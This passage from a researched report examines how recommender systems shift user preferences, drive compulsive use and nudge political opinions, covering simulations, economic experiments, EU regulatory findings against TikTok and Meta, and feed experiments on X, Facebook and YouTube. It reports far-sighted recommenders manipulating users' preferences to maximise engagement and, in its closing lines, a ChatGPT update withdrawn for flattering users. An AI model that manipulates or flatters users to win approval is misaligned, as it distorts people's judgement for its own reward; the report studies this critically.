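Their simulated users gradually adopt preferences that suit the content they expect to see, a rule adapted from an economic theory. The researchers also made users choose less randomly when their preferences were near either of two sets, which created an incentive for a recommender to move users toward those sets. They trained one myopic recommender and one that used reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement. They then retrained both with an objective that also counted the two safe measures.

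| Recommender | Engagement | Value under starting preferences | Value under random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, new objective | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, new objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by shifting users' preferences so that they liked things they would otherwise have disliked. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but much less.

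With the new objective, the far-sighted recommender did best on both safe measures. Avoiding a slow side effect requires some forecast of it, which a myopic system doesn't have. A long horizon is dangerous when the objective counts only engagement, but it helps when the objective includes the user's earlier preferences. However, engagement was 30% lower than with the far-sighted system that optimized engagement alone, so a platform would need a strong reason to switch.

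A real platform couldn't observe these preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from users' choices. When they used this model both to train and to evaluate recommenders, it correctly ranked the one with the new objective above the one that optimized only for engagement. But it greatly overestimated the engagement-only recommender's total, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company that relied on such estimates might choose the better of two designs and still underestimate the harm done by the worse one.

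### Facebook's amplification study

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), researchers from Harvard and Facebook combined a mathematical model with an experiment on a real video recommender. Their model gives each item a score *s*, the dot product of a user vector and an item vector, and turns it into a predicted chance of a like with the logistic function σ. The user's real chance is slightly further from 50% than the prediction:

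$$\pi=\sigma(s)+\gamma\,a(s)\,r(s),\qquad r(s)\approx2.33\,s\,e^{-s^2}$$

The number γ measures how easily the user is influenced, and *a*(*s*) keeps the result between 0 and 1. If *s* = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the user's actual chance has already risen to 69%. The system then raises its score to match, the user's chance rises a little further, and the cycle repeats.

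Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this process never settles. The length of the system's vector for the user grows at every step, so its estimates of the user's tastes keep getting stronger. But the steps soon become tiny, and for strong preferences the drift becomes too slow to matter much. At *s* = 2, for example, the system predicts 88.1% and the user's real chance is 88.3%.

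In the live experiment, Facebook reduced people's exposure to potentially objectionable videos, and engagement rose by up to 2%. Facebook (2021) called the results "highly encouraging" because the change both protected users and improved their experience.

The result is useful evidence about policy, but it doesn't test the model of drift. Engagement could have risen because many people dislike objectionable videos, without anyone's preferences changing. The result also suggests that the existing recommender wasn't maximizing engagement. If objectionable videos had been its best way to get clicks, showing fewer of them should have lowered engagement.

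### The assumed user

The main weakness of all these simulations is that the researchers chose the rules for how users change. Rossi's reader moves towards an opposing article, while Kasirzadeh and Evans's users move away from one. If Kasirzadeh and Evans's left-wing users followed Rossi's rule, right-wing posts would make them more moderate, and the polarizing strategy would fail. Both rules are plausible for some people and subjects. The simulations show what a recommender would do to a given kind of user, but not which kind real people are.

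Simulation results depend on how users choose items as well as on how their preferences change. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) simulated users with fixed tastes, where extreme topics appealed strongly to only a few people. Users who followed recommendations blindly ended up with niche content, while those who picked what they liked mostly skipped it, and the recommender could then learn to show it less. A simulation or audit whose users click on whatever they see can therefore easily exaggerate a recommender's effect.

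A company can test some parts of these models with real data by checking whether they predict people's choices correctly. Carroll and colleagues found that errors in such predictions were a good sign that their assumptions about how users choose were wrong. But people can make the same choices for different reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who click on the same articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the photos.

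Field data can also leave it unclear whether users' preferences changed. In the bedtime-video experiment that Luo and colleagues studied, the recommender changed what it showed, but users' tastes may have stayed the same.

Google's study of ads comes closest to measuring a lasting change in users. People who had seen more poor ads became less willing to click, which is the opposite of the change Russell claimed.

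## TikTok and compulsive use: what feeds do to time and habit

People often confuse how much of their time on feeds the recommender causes with how much of it they would choose on reflection. A recommender that finds better guitar lessons can keep someone watching for an extra hour they are glad to have spent. Someone else may check a news site forty times a day and wish they didn't, even though the site has no recommender.

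### Paying people to stay off their phones

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied the time that people would rather not spend on their phones. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through ads on Facebook and Instagram, and installed an app on their Android phones that recorded screen time. They focused on six apps that participants found especially tempting (Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and the web browser), which did not include TikTok.

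The three economists define addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow, and self-control problems mean that people use it more than they would have chosen in advance. To test for habit formation, the economists offered to pay a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use during a three-week period, and announced the offer three weeks before that period began.

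| Three-week period | Daily use of the six apps, compared with people who got no offer |
|---|---|
| After the announcement, before the payments | Little or no change |
| During the payments | 56 minutes less (39%) |
| Just after the payments | 19 minutes less |
| The next three weeks | 12 minutes less |

People still used the apps less after the payments stopped, as we would expect if social media use is a habit. Some of this lasting drop could also come from the recommender, which has less recent data about a person after three weeks of light use, so its suggestions may be less tempting for a while.

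Participants predicted the after-effect quite accurately. Someone who acted on that prediction would have started cutting down before the payments began, since a weaker habit makes the bonus easier to earn. But participants cut down early by at most 12% of the amount the model predicts for people who take their habits fully into account. They knew that habits form but largely ignored this when they acted, so in this respect they were almost as myopic as the recommender.

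The after-effect shrank by about a third in three weeks. At that rate, half of it disappears every four or five weeks, though this estimate is rough because it rests on two measurements. Because the average drifted back towards its old level by itself, a platform can easily preserve such a habit, at least on average. The figures don't show whether each individual's habits are equally stable.

### The time people would rather not spend

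Allcott and colleagues also gave a random group a tool for setting their own daily limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases participants could not override a limit on the spot, as they can with the tools built into their phones. Participants got no reward for setting limits, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the end of the experiment. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16%) on the six apps than people without the tool.

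The 22 minutes understates the effect of poor self-control, because habits amplify it. An extra half hour tonight makes an extra half hour next week more likely. The bonus results allow a rough estimate of this amplification. A cut of 56 minutes led to a further cut of 19 minutes in the next period and 12 in the one after. If the after-effect keeps shrinking at that rate, each minute that someone cuts directly eventually leads to a total cut of

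$$1+\frac{19}{56}\left(1+\frac{12}{19}+\left(\frac{12}{19}\right)^2+\dots\right)\approx1.9\text{ minutes}$$

which turns 22 minutes into about 42. The full model in *Digital Addiction* gives 48 minutes, or 31% of all use of the six apps. In a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) round this to about a third.

By this measure, people would still choose about two-thirds of the time they spend on these apps. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade, and the experiment took place at the start of the coronavirus pandemic. The participants were also volunteers, although reweighting them to resemble the US population made the estimate larger. Participants given either the bonus or the limits reported losing less sleep to their phones and using them less mindlessly. The bonus also improved concentration, but Allcott and colleagues found no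 statistically significant effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

The 31% includes time in a web browser and time that people spend answering friends when they meant to be asleep. It also leaves out any time that a recommender adds and the user welcomes, so it doesn't measure the recommender's share. To find that share, a researcher would have to change the recommender and leave the rest of the app alone.

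### Separating the recommender from autoplay and notifications

A feed comes with other features that affect how long people stay. Infinite scroll removes the end of the page, autoplay starts the next video without a tap, and notifications bring people back. Suppose a user opens an app 8 times a day, and has a 4% chance of leaving after each half-minute video. A session then lasts 25 videos on average, and daily use is

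$$8\times\frac{1}{0.04}\times0.5=100\text{ minutes}$$

Notifications raise the number of sessions, while autoplay and a good recommender lower the chance that a user leaves after each video. The recommender can do this without forecasting the whole session. If it picks each next video well enough to lower that chance from 5% to 4%, the average session becomes a quarter longer.

The features' effects also multiply rather than add. If this user would open the app only 6 times a day without notifications, turning them off saves 25 minutes. If an unpersonalized feed would raise the chance of leaving to 5%, switching to one saves 20 minutes. Doing both saves 40 minutes, less than the sum of 45. The recommender's share of the 100 minutes therefore depends on which other features are on.

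Some platform experiments isolate one feature. In Facebook's notification test, people who got fewer notifications eventually spent more time on Facebook, so a rule against notifications might not reduce use, although the test did keep the most relevant ones. YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos changed only the ranking, but both rankings it compared were personalized, so it can't show the effect of personalization itself.

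Total time spent on TikTok cannot show how much autoplay and the recommender each contribute, since both would lengthen sessions. A platform could separate their effects by randomly assigning users to four groups, one for each combination of the two features on or off.

### The European cases against TikTok

Regulators have mostly considered these features together. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, including those to mental health, and to take effective measures against them. TikTok has about 170 million users there. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

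In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the risks of its design. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the "highly personalised" recommender as the features of concern. According to the Commission, a constant supply of new content puts users on "autopilot" and may weaken their self-control. It accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors use it at night. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) reports that TikTok called this a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform.

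Night-time use is a reasonable warning sign, but it doesn't prove that TikTok is keeping a teenager awake. Some teenagers would be up anyway, and some may open TikTok because they can't sleep.

The Commission's finding of 6 November concerns the recommender specifically. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials told reporters it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. A rabbit hole here is a long run of similar videos that the feed supplies because the user watched earlier ones. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* lists sadness, isolation and body image as subjects where such repetition can do harm.

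Investigators deliberately looked at legal videos that TikTok's rules allow, such as clips of what somebody eats in a day. Officials argued that one such video is harmless but hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable person's mental health. They also said that refreshing the feed gets users out of a rabbit hole only briefly, that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while, and that TikTok's "dispersion" system, which is supposed to break up runs of similar videos, is ineffective. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

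TikTok's 2025 risk report acknowledges that recommenders may narrow what people see and contribute to extended use, according to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026). TikTok rated the risk from a broad group of online harms as "medium-high" before its countermeasures and "medium" after them. Its evidence for the lower rating included the number of rule-breaking videos it had removed. Isola points out that removal numbers can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that break no rules. TikTok also counted how many people used its tools, but that count doesn't show whether the tools changed what those people saw.

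The Commission says its investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and did not need the exact algorithm. This is a sensible way to find out whether the feed repeats itself. Finding out whether the repetition makes people unhappy is much harder, because people who are already sad may watch more sad videos.

TikTok may have the data to answer that. According to an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg and cited by Martin, the company kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive its changes to limit repeated harmful content. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after the app had shown him a stream of videos related to sadness and suicide. His death alone cannot establish what the safeguard would have done. But if TikTok chose the group at random, comparing its members with other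 users could show how much the safeguard reduces repetition and whether that improves users' well-being.

In a preliminary finding, the Commission accuses a company of breaching its legal duties, and the company can still respond. To establish that TikTok failed to examine a risk properly, the Commission does not have to show how many hours of use or how much distress the recommender caused. In March, a month after announcing its finding on addictive design, the Commission had still not published the full text, so outsiders could not check the evidence. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, counts the November finding as the fifth against TikTok and reports that none has yet had far-reaching consequences.

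### Facebook and Instagram

The European Commission made a similar accusation against Meta in July 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It again treated the recommender, autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications as one design, and said Meta had disregarded how optimizing formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. The Commission is still separately investigating rabbit holes on both platforms.

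Meta replied that the Commission had overlooked its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and cap daily use at 15 minutes. The Commission considers such controls effective only if parents have the time and skill to use them. Egypt Independent's *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds* (2026), a republished CNN story, cites a study by researchers at New York University and Northeastern University who judged 66% of Instagram's safety tools broken or too hard for a young person to find. The researchers also criticized how easily young people can dismiss the time reminders. Meta answered that the reminders work as intended because they leave the decision to the user.

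Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Commission's case against Meta "contestable" and describes the announcement as mainly strategic and symbolic.

### A verdict in Los Angeles

An American jury has gone further than the Commission and found that platform design harmed a particular person. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. She sued Meta, Google's YouTube, TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

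In March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jurors found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. Fortune (2026) reports that they also found both companies had acted with malice. They set damages at $6 million, half of it punitive, and Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) puts Meta's share at 70%. The judge refused a new trial in June. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

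The verdict addresses causation, which the European findings mostly leave out. But a "substantial factor" need not be the main cause, and a civil jury only has to find it more likely than not that the apps were one. Nobody can observe Kaley's childhood without Instagram and YouTube, so the jurors had to infer from testimony what an experimenter would learn from a control group. The verdict also doesn't show how many other children the apps have harmed.

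The verdict also did not separate the recommender's effect from that of other features. US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post, and Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay. The jurors divided the damages between two companies, but they had no reason to work out how much of the harm came from the feed, autoplay or notifications. The decision could still influence thousands of similar lawsuits.

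### Slowing or breaking the loop

The Commission's proposed remedies would act on different parts of the loop.

| Proposed change | Case | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off infinite scroll, and for Meta also autoplay | TikTok (February), Meta | The user has to choose to continue |
| Effective screen-time breaks | TikTok (February), Meta | The loop stops for a while |
| Make recommendations less engagement-oriented | Meta | The recommender pursues a different goal |
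| Stop using viewing time as a signal | TikTok (November) | The recommender loses its most plentiful measurement |
| Rely more on what users say they want | TikTok (November) | Stated wishes count for more than habits |
| Test the algorithm regularly | TikTok (November) | TikTok has to look for slow side effects |

Dropping viewing time would probably change TikTok most. At TikTok's reaction rate of about 5%, a yes-or-no record of reactions carries about 0.3 bits per video. Viewing time, which the system can record for every video, would carry 2 bits if it fell equally often into four ranges, about seven times as much. Without viewing time, the recommender could still learn someone's tastes, but more slowly and mainly from what the person did on purpose.

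It might also make the "not interested" button work better. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) reports the Commission's view that TikTok prioritises viewing time over a user's request to see less of something. Someone who presses the button once and then lingers on the next twenty diet videos sends one signal against them and twenty in favour.

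Following users' stated wishes is not always safe, though. A teenager with an eating disorder may deliberately search for diet videos and like every one of them. A recommender that followed those requests would still fill the teenager's feed with diet videos, so it would also need a limit on repetition.

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September, would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Depending on how "solely" is interpreted, a platform might comply by adding one survey answer to a formula that still consists mostly of clicks and viewing time.

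The experiment in *Digital Addiction* provides some causal evidence on breaks and time limits. The Commission complains that TikTok's and Meta's time tools are too easy to dismiss. Allcott and colleagues tested limits that were hard to override, and these cut use by 16% even though participants set them themselves. But participants had also completed surveys that guided them in choosing limits to match their ideal screen time. Allcott and colleagues expect the tool would have reduced use less if they had simply made it available.

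## Field experiments on feeds and political views

Several teams have randomly assigned people to different feeds and then surveyed them to test whether a feed changes political views. Their results seem at first to contradict each other.

### Seven weeks on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found the clearest effect on opinions. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 4,965 active X users in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of X's two feeds, the algorithmic For You feed or the Following feed, which was chronological at the time. They paid participants a few dollars to use the assigned feed for about seven weeks. X was not involved in the experiment.

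Before it began, 76% of the participants were using For You and 24% were using Following. Random assignment therefore produced four groups.

| At the end of the seven weeks | Stayed on Following | Switched to For You | Stayed on For You | Switched to Following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
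| Call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Don't view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on increased people's engagement with X by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their opinions to the right. They gave more priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime (0.11 standard deviations) and became more favourable to Russia's side in the war (0.12). An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

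An effect of 0.12 is small for any one person. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the group that switched to For You would be more conservative than a random person from the group that stayed on Following about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The algorithm changed people's views on the news but had no detectable effect on which party they supported or on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Most of the change came from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views barely changed, but the sample was too small to be sure that the groups differed.

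Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. This test had the larger starting group, with 3,759 people on For You compared with 1,206 on Following, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the result. The estimates rule out a move back of more than about 0.03 standard deviations. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the result is nearly three standard errors from an effect equal and opposite to that of switching the algorithm on, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance.

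After seven weeks, people who had switched to For You gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. That comparison isn't randomized, because people had chosen their original feed, but it hints that the effect levels off within weeks, as ads blindness did at Google within months. In *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, an article for Bocconi University, Costa asks what a few years could do if seven weeks can shift opinions. On this evidence, a few years would perhaps not shift them much further, as long as the feed keeps promoting the same kind of content.

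### The accounts people went on following

To see what the algorithm promotes, Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of For You and 14.6% of Following. Liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds, probably because Democrats outnumbered Republicans in the sample. The feeds differed more in who wrote the posts. News organizations wrote 11.3% of the posts in For You and 26.7% in Following, while political activists wrote 27.3% in For You and 21.5% in Following.

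The rightward slant of Twitter's algorithm predates Elon Musk's ownership. Twitter had kept a control group of nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compared the algorithmic feed with that group's and found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries.

People who switched to For You also began to follow more conservative activists, an increase of 0.18 standard deviations, but not more liberals or news outlets. These choices then changed their Following feed too. Gauthier and colleagues found that, at the end of the seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the Following feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had been on For You.

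The researchers propose that the asymmetry arises because For You introduces people to accounts, and the ones they follow stay on their list when the algorithm is off. Someone who has used For You for years has already done most of this following, so turning it off changes little. If this is right, part of the lasting effect comes from the list of followed accounts. That part may not be a change in preferences, because users who emptied the list might return to their earlier views.

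The persistence of the new following patterns is an inference, because the experiment did not test whether they last after people switch back to the chronological feed. Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, writes that they endured. But no participant turned the algorithm on and then off again during the experiment, and the last survey took place while people were still on their assigned feed. The participants who turned the algorithm off had already chosen which accounts to follow before the study began, for reasons nobody recorded. A direct test would turn For You on for a random group, turn it off, and repeat the survey questions some months later.

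An alternative explanation for the asymmetry is that people who actively choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm from people who accept the default. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on age, education and other characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that a difference in personality, such as a desire for control, could still explain some of it.

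### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the X experiment, the best evidence came from a partnership between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less abuse. Yet their political knowledge, polarization and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

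In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues kept the algorithm but made it demote all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. The 23,377 participants included a control group that kept the ordinary feed. Over three months, like-minded sources supplied 36% of posts in the treated group and 54% in the control group, or 92 and 143 posts a day. None of eight measures of attitudes changed significantly. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all of them. Treated users partly offset the change by reacting more readily to the like-minded posts they still saw.

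In a third experiment, the researchers removed all reshared posts from people's feeds. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), this did not change polarization either.

These null results are precise, but they conflict with the X experiment less than the headlines suggest. On both platforms, switching between an algorithmic and a chronological feed had no detectable effect on affective polarization. The X experiment found an effect on whether people's opinions moved left or right, whereas Nyhan and colleagues mainly measured whether people became more extreme or more loyal to their own side's positions. A feed that moved everybody slightly to the right would make conservatives look more loyal and liberals less so, and the two changes would largely cancel out.

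### The dispute over the comparison feed

An experiment of this kind compares a new feed with the ordinary one, so its results depend on how the ordinary feed worked at the time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that during the experiment Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the changes coincided with a fall of about 24% in the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources.

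Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut that content by 24% throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been about 22%. The right correction is probably smaller, because the experiment began on 24 September and untrustworthy content began to fall only on 3 November. On these figures, the ordinary algorithm still showed less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, though "untrustworthy" is defined differently in the two datasets.

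The criticism applies less to the findings on attitudes, but it does mean that for about half of the three months, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. If the usual version divides people more, the experiment would have underestimated the effect of turning it off. Outsiders can't easily check this because Meta has not disclosed when most of the 63 changes took effect or exactly what they did. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, whose job was to evaluate the partnership, called its studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

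### Half a video on YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube so that they did not need a platform's cooperation. In four experiments, 8,883 people watched real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, for an average of 23 minutes. In the first three experiments, each person watched a starting video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. A random half of the participants saw two recommendations on the same side as the last video and two on the other side. The rest saw three on the same side and one on the other.

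The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their policy views. On a scale of policy views from 0 to 1, nearly all the effects were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were two shifts in the conservative direction, of 0.03 and 0.05, both in the same experiment. In the fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, and neither type of sequence had a substantial effect on their opinions.

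Liu and colleagues describe the three-to-one version as much more slanted than YouTube itself, but it only slightly changed what people saw. It raised the share of same-side videos that people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, or about a quarter to half of one extra video over four choices. The starting video had a larger effect on people with moderate views, whom the researchers randomly assigned to a liberal or a conservative one. So the videos could persuade, at least for the few minutes before the survey, but changing one recommendation in four rarely changed which videos people saw.

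### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski et al., 2024), later published in Science, targeted content more directly. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their For You feed as it loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four. After three days with no changes, the extension spent a week pushing flagged posts far down the feed for one randomly assigned group and inserting extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group.

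Participants rated the other party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. The group that saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer, and the group that saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that feelings between the parties change by about that much in three years. Each estimate is barely distinguishable from zero, but two separate experiments with effects in opposite directions are more convincing than either alone. Most participants noticed nothing unusual.

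The first treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, while the second increased it by only 23%, yet the effects were about the same size. The estimates are too rough to prove that adding such posts has a larger effect than removing them. Neil Malhotra, who worked on the Meta experiments, had raised that possibility, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*. Nyhan and colleagues had raised it too, but for ethical reasons they had only reduced exposure to like-minded sources.

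The changes in anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling had disappeared by the next day's survey. The change in feelings towards the other party remained, but nobody measured it again.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X. It ran for six months, from before the 2024 election until after the inauguration, and tested five ways of reordering, replacing or adding posts, three of which came from a competition among researchers. One method promoted posts it rated as compassionate or curious, and another inserted news from reliable sources. Together, the five methods narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees, and lowered an index of polarization by 0.03 standard deviations. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds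 a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | Length | Change | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Algorithm on | 0.12 standard deviations to the right |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Algorithm off | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users | 3 months | Algorithm off | None detected |
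| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | A third fewer like-minded posts | None detected, 0.12 or more ruled out |
| Liu and colleagues, imitation YouTube | 8,883 | 23 minutes | More one-sided recommendations | Mostly none, at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | 1,256 | 1 week | Fewer or more hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
| Stray and colleagues, three platforms | 9,386 | 6 months | Five new rankings | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

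Gauthier and colleagues emphasize the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off, which fits both their results and Meta's. They add that experiments in which people left Facebook altogether did find political effects. Leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm. But a lasting list of followed accounts can't explain all the effects, because Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings by removing posts.

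How the change affected the feed's content probably matters as much. A chronological feed on Facebook contained less abuse but more politics and more untrustworthy sources, and these differences may have had opposing effects. Piccardi and colleagues removed almost all of one kind of post and left the rest unchanged. One expert told Science Media Centre Spain that experiments that adjust the ideological mix often have little effect, while those aimed at animosity have a measurable effect.

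The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. About half the posts in the X experiment were political, compared with 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. Rearranging a Facebook feed therefore affects far fewer political posts.

The experiments also differed in timing. In the autumn of 2020, Americans were hearing about the election from many other sources, so one feed added little. The X experiment took place in a summer without a national election, and its participants answered questions about stories that were still developing. Joshua Tucker, who co-led the academic side of the Meta project, told Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that a study in a quieter period, or one lasting two years instead of three months, might have found different results.

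Length of exposure explains little of the pattern within the range researchers have tested. One week of fewer hostile posts had at least as large an effect as six months of the five new rankings. The comparison is loose, because Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people with enough politics in their feeds, while Stray and colleagues could not change what people saw on their phones. Still, if small daily effects added up, six months should have produced a far larger effect than one week did. No experiment has lasted for years or started with people who were new to social media.

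All of these experiments are limited in that they changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's alone. Iyer notes that the friends of Meta's participants still had the algorithm, which influenced what they saw and passed on. Milli and colleagues point out that such experiments also don't capture changes in what people post. Facebook's own tests in 2018 didn't capture them either. Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopted them.

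### Side effects and aimed effects

X's published formula ranks posts by predicted reactions, which do not include opinions of Zelensky. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi describes the shift as a possible by-product of optimizing for attention. Any political effect of the feeds that Meta's researchers switched off would also be a by-product. The shift of 0.12 standard deviations on X is therefore a side effect, and a platform that deliberately tried to change political views could have a much larger one.

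Piccardi and Stray came closer to targeting an effect, because they chose posts they expected to change people's feelings. But their rankings did not adapt to how a participant's answers changed. Theory did not reliably predict which methods would work. Only two of Stray's five methods individually had a statistically significant effect on polarization, and one of those was the added news, which the researchers had designed to improve people's knowledge of current events. Across the five methods, knowledge did not improve.

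A platform that wanted to change opinions could use A/B tests, as it already does for clicks. By the usual sample-size rule, detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations takes about 1,100 survey answers in each group, which a large platform can easily collect. An adjustment with a tenth of the effect would need about 110,000 answers per group, which is slow but feasible. If the effect on opinions comes through new follows, a platform could instead optimize for follows of the accounts it favours and see the results within hours. However, Gauthier and colleagues did not assign follows at random, so nobody knows how much follows contribute to the effect.

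A platform's owner may have political aims. Graham and a colleague found that after Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, and right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than progressive ones. A deliberate change to the ranking could explain this, but so could ordinary interest in the news, since a gunman had tried to kill Trump the same day.

Even a platform that tried to shift political views would probably face limits, because political attitudes are hard to change, people get information elsewhere, and participants in Stray's experiment reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. No published experiment has tested a feed that repeatedly measures a political opinion and adjusts its content to steer it, so we don't know how large a deliberate effect could be. The existing experiments support only the narrower claim that a feed can move its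 users' average opinion by a small amount within weeks. The largest shift was on Zelensky, where switching to the For You feed changed the answers of about one person in 14, on balance.

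## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: the same loop in a chatbot

A feed has to infer its users' opinions from clicks, but chatbot users often type theirs out. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default language model at the time, that it had trained partly on users' approval. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users.

### Thumbs up as a reward

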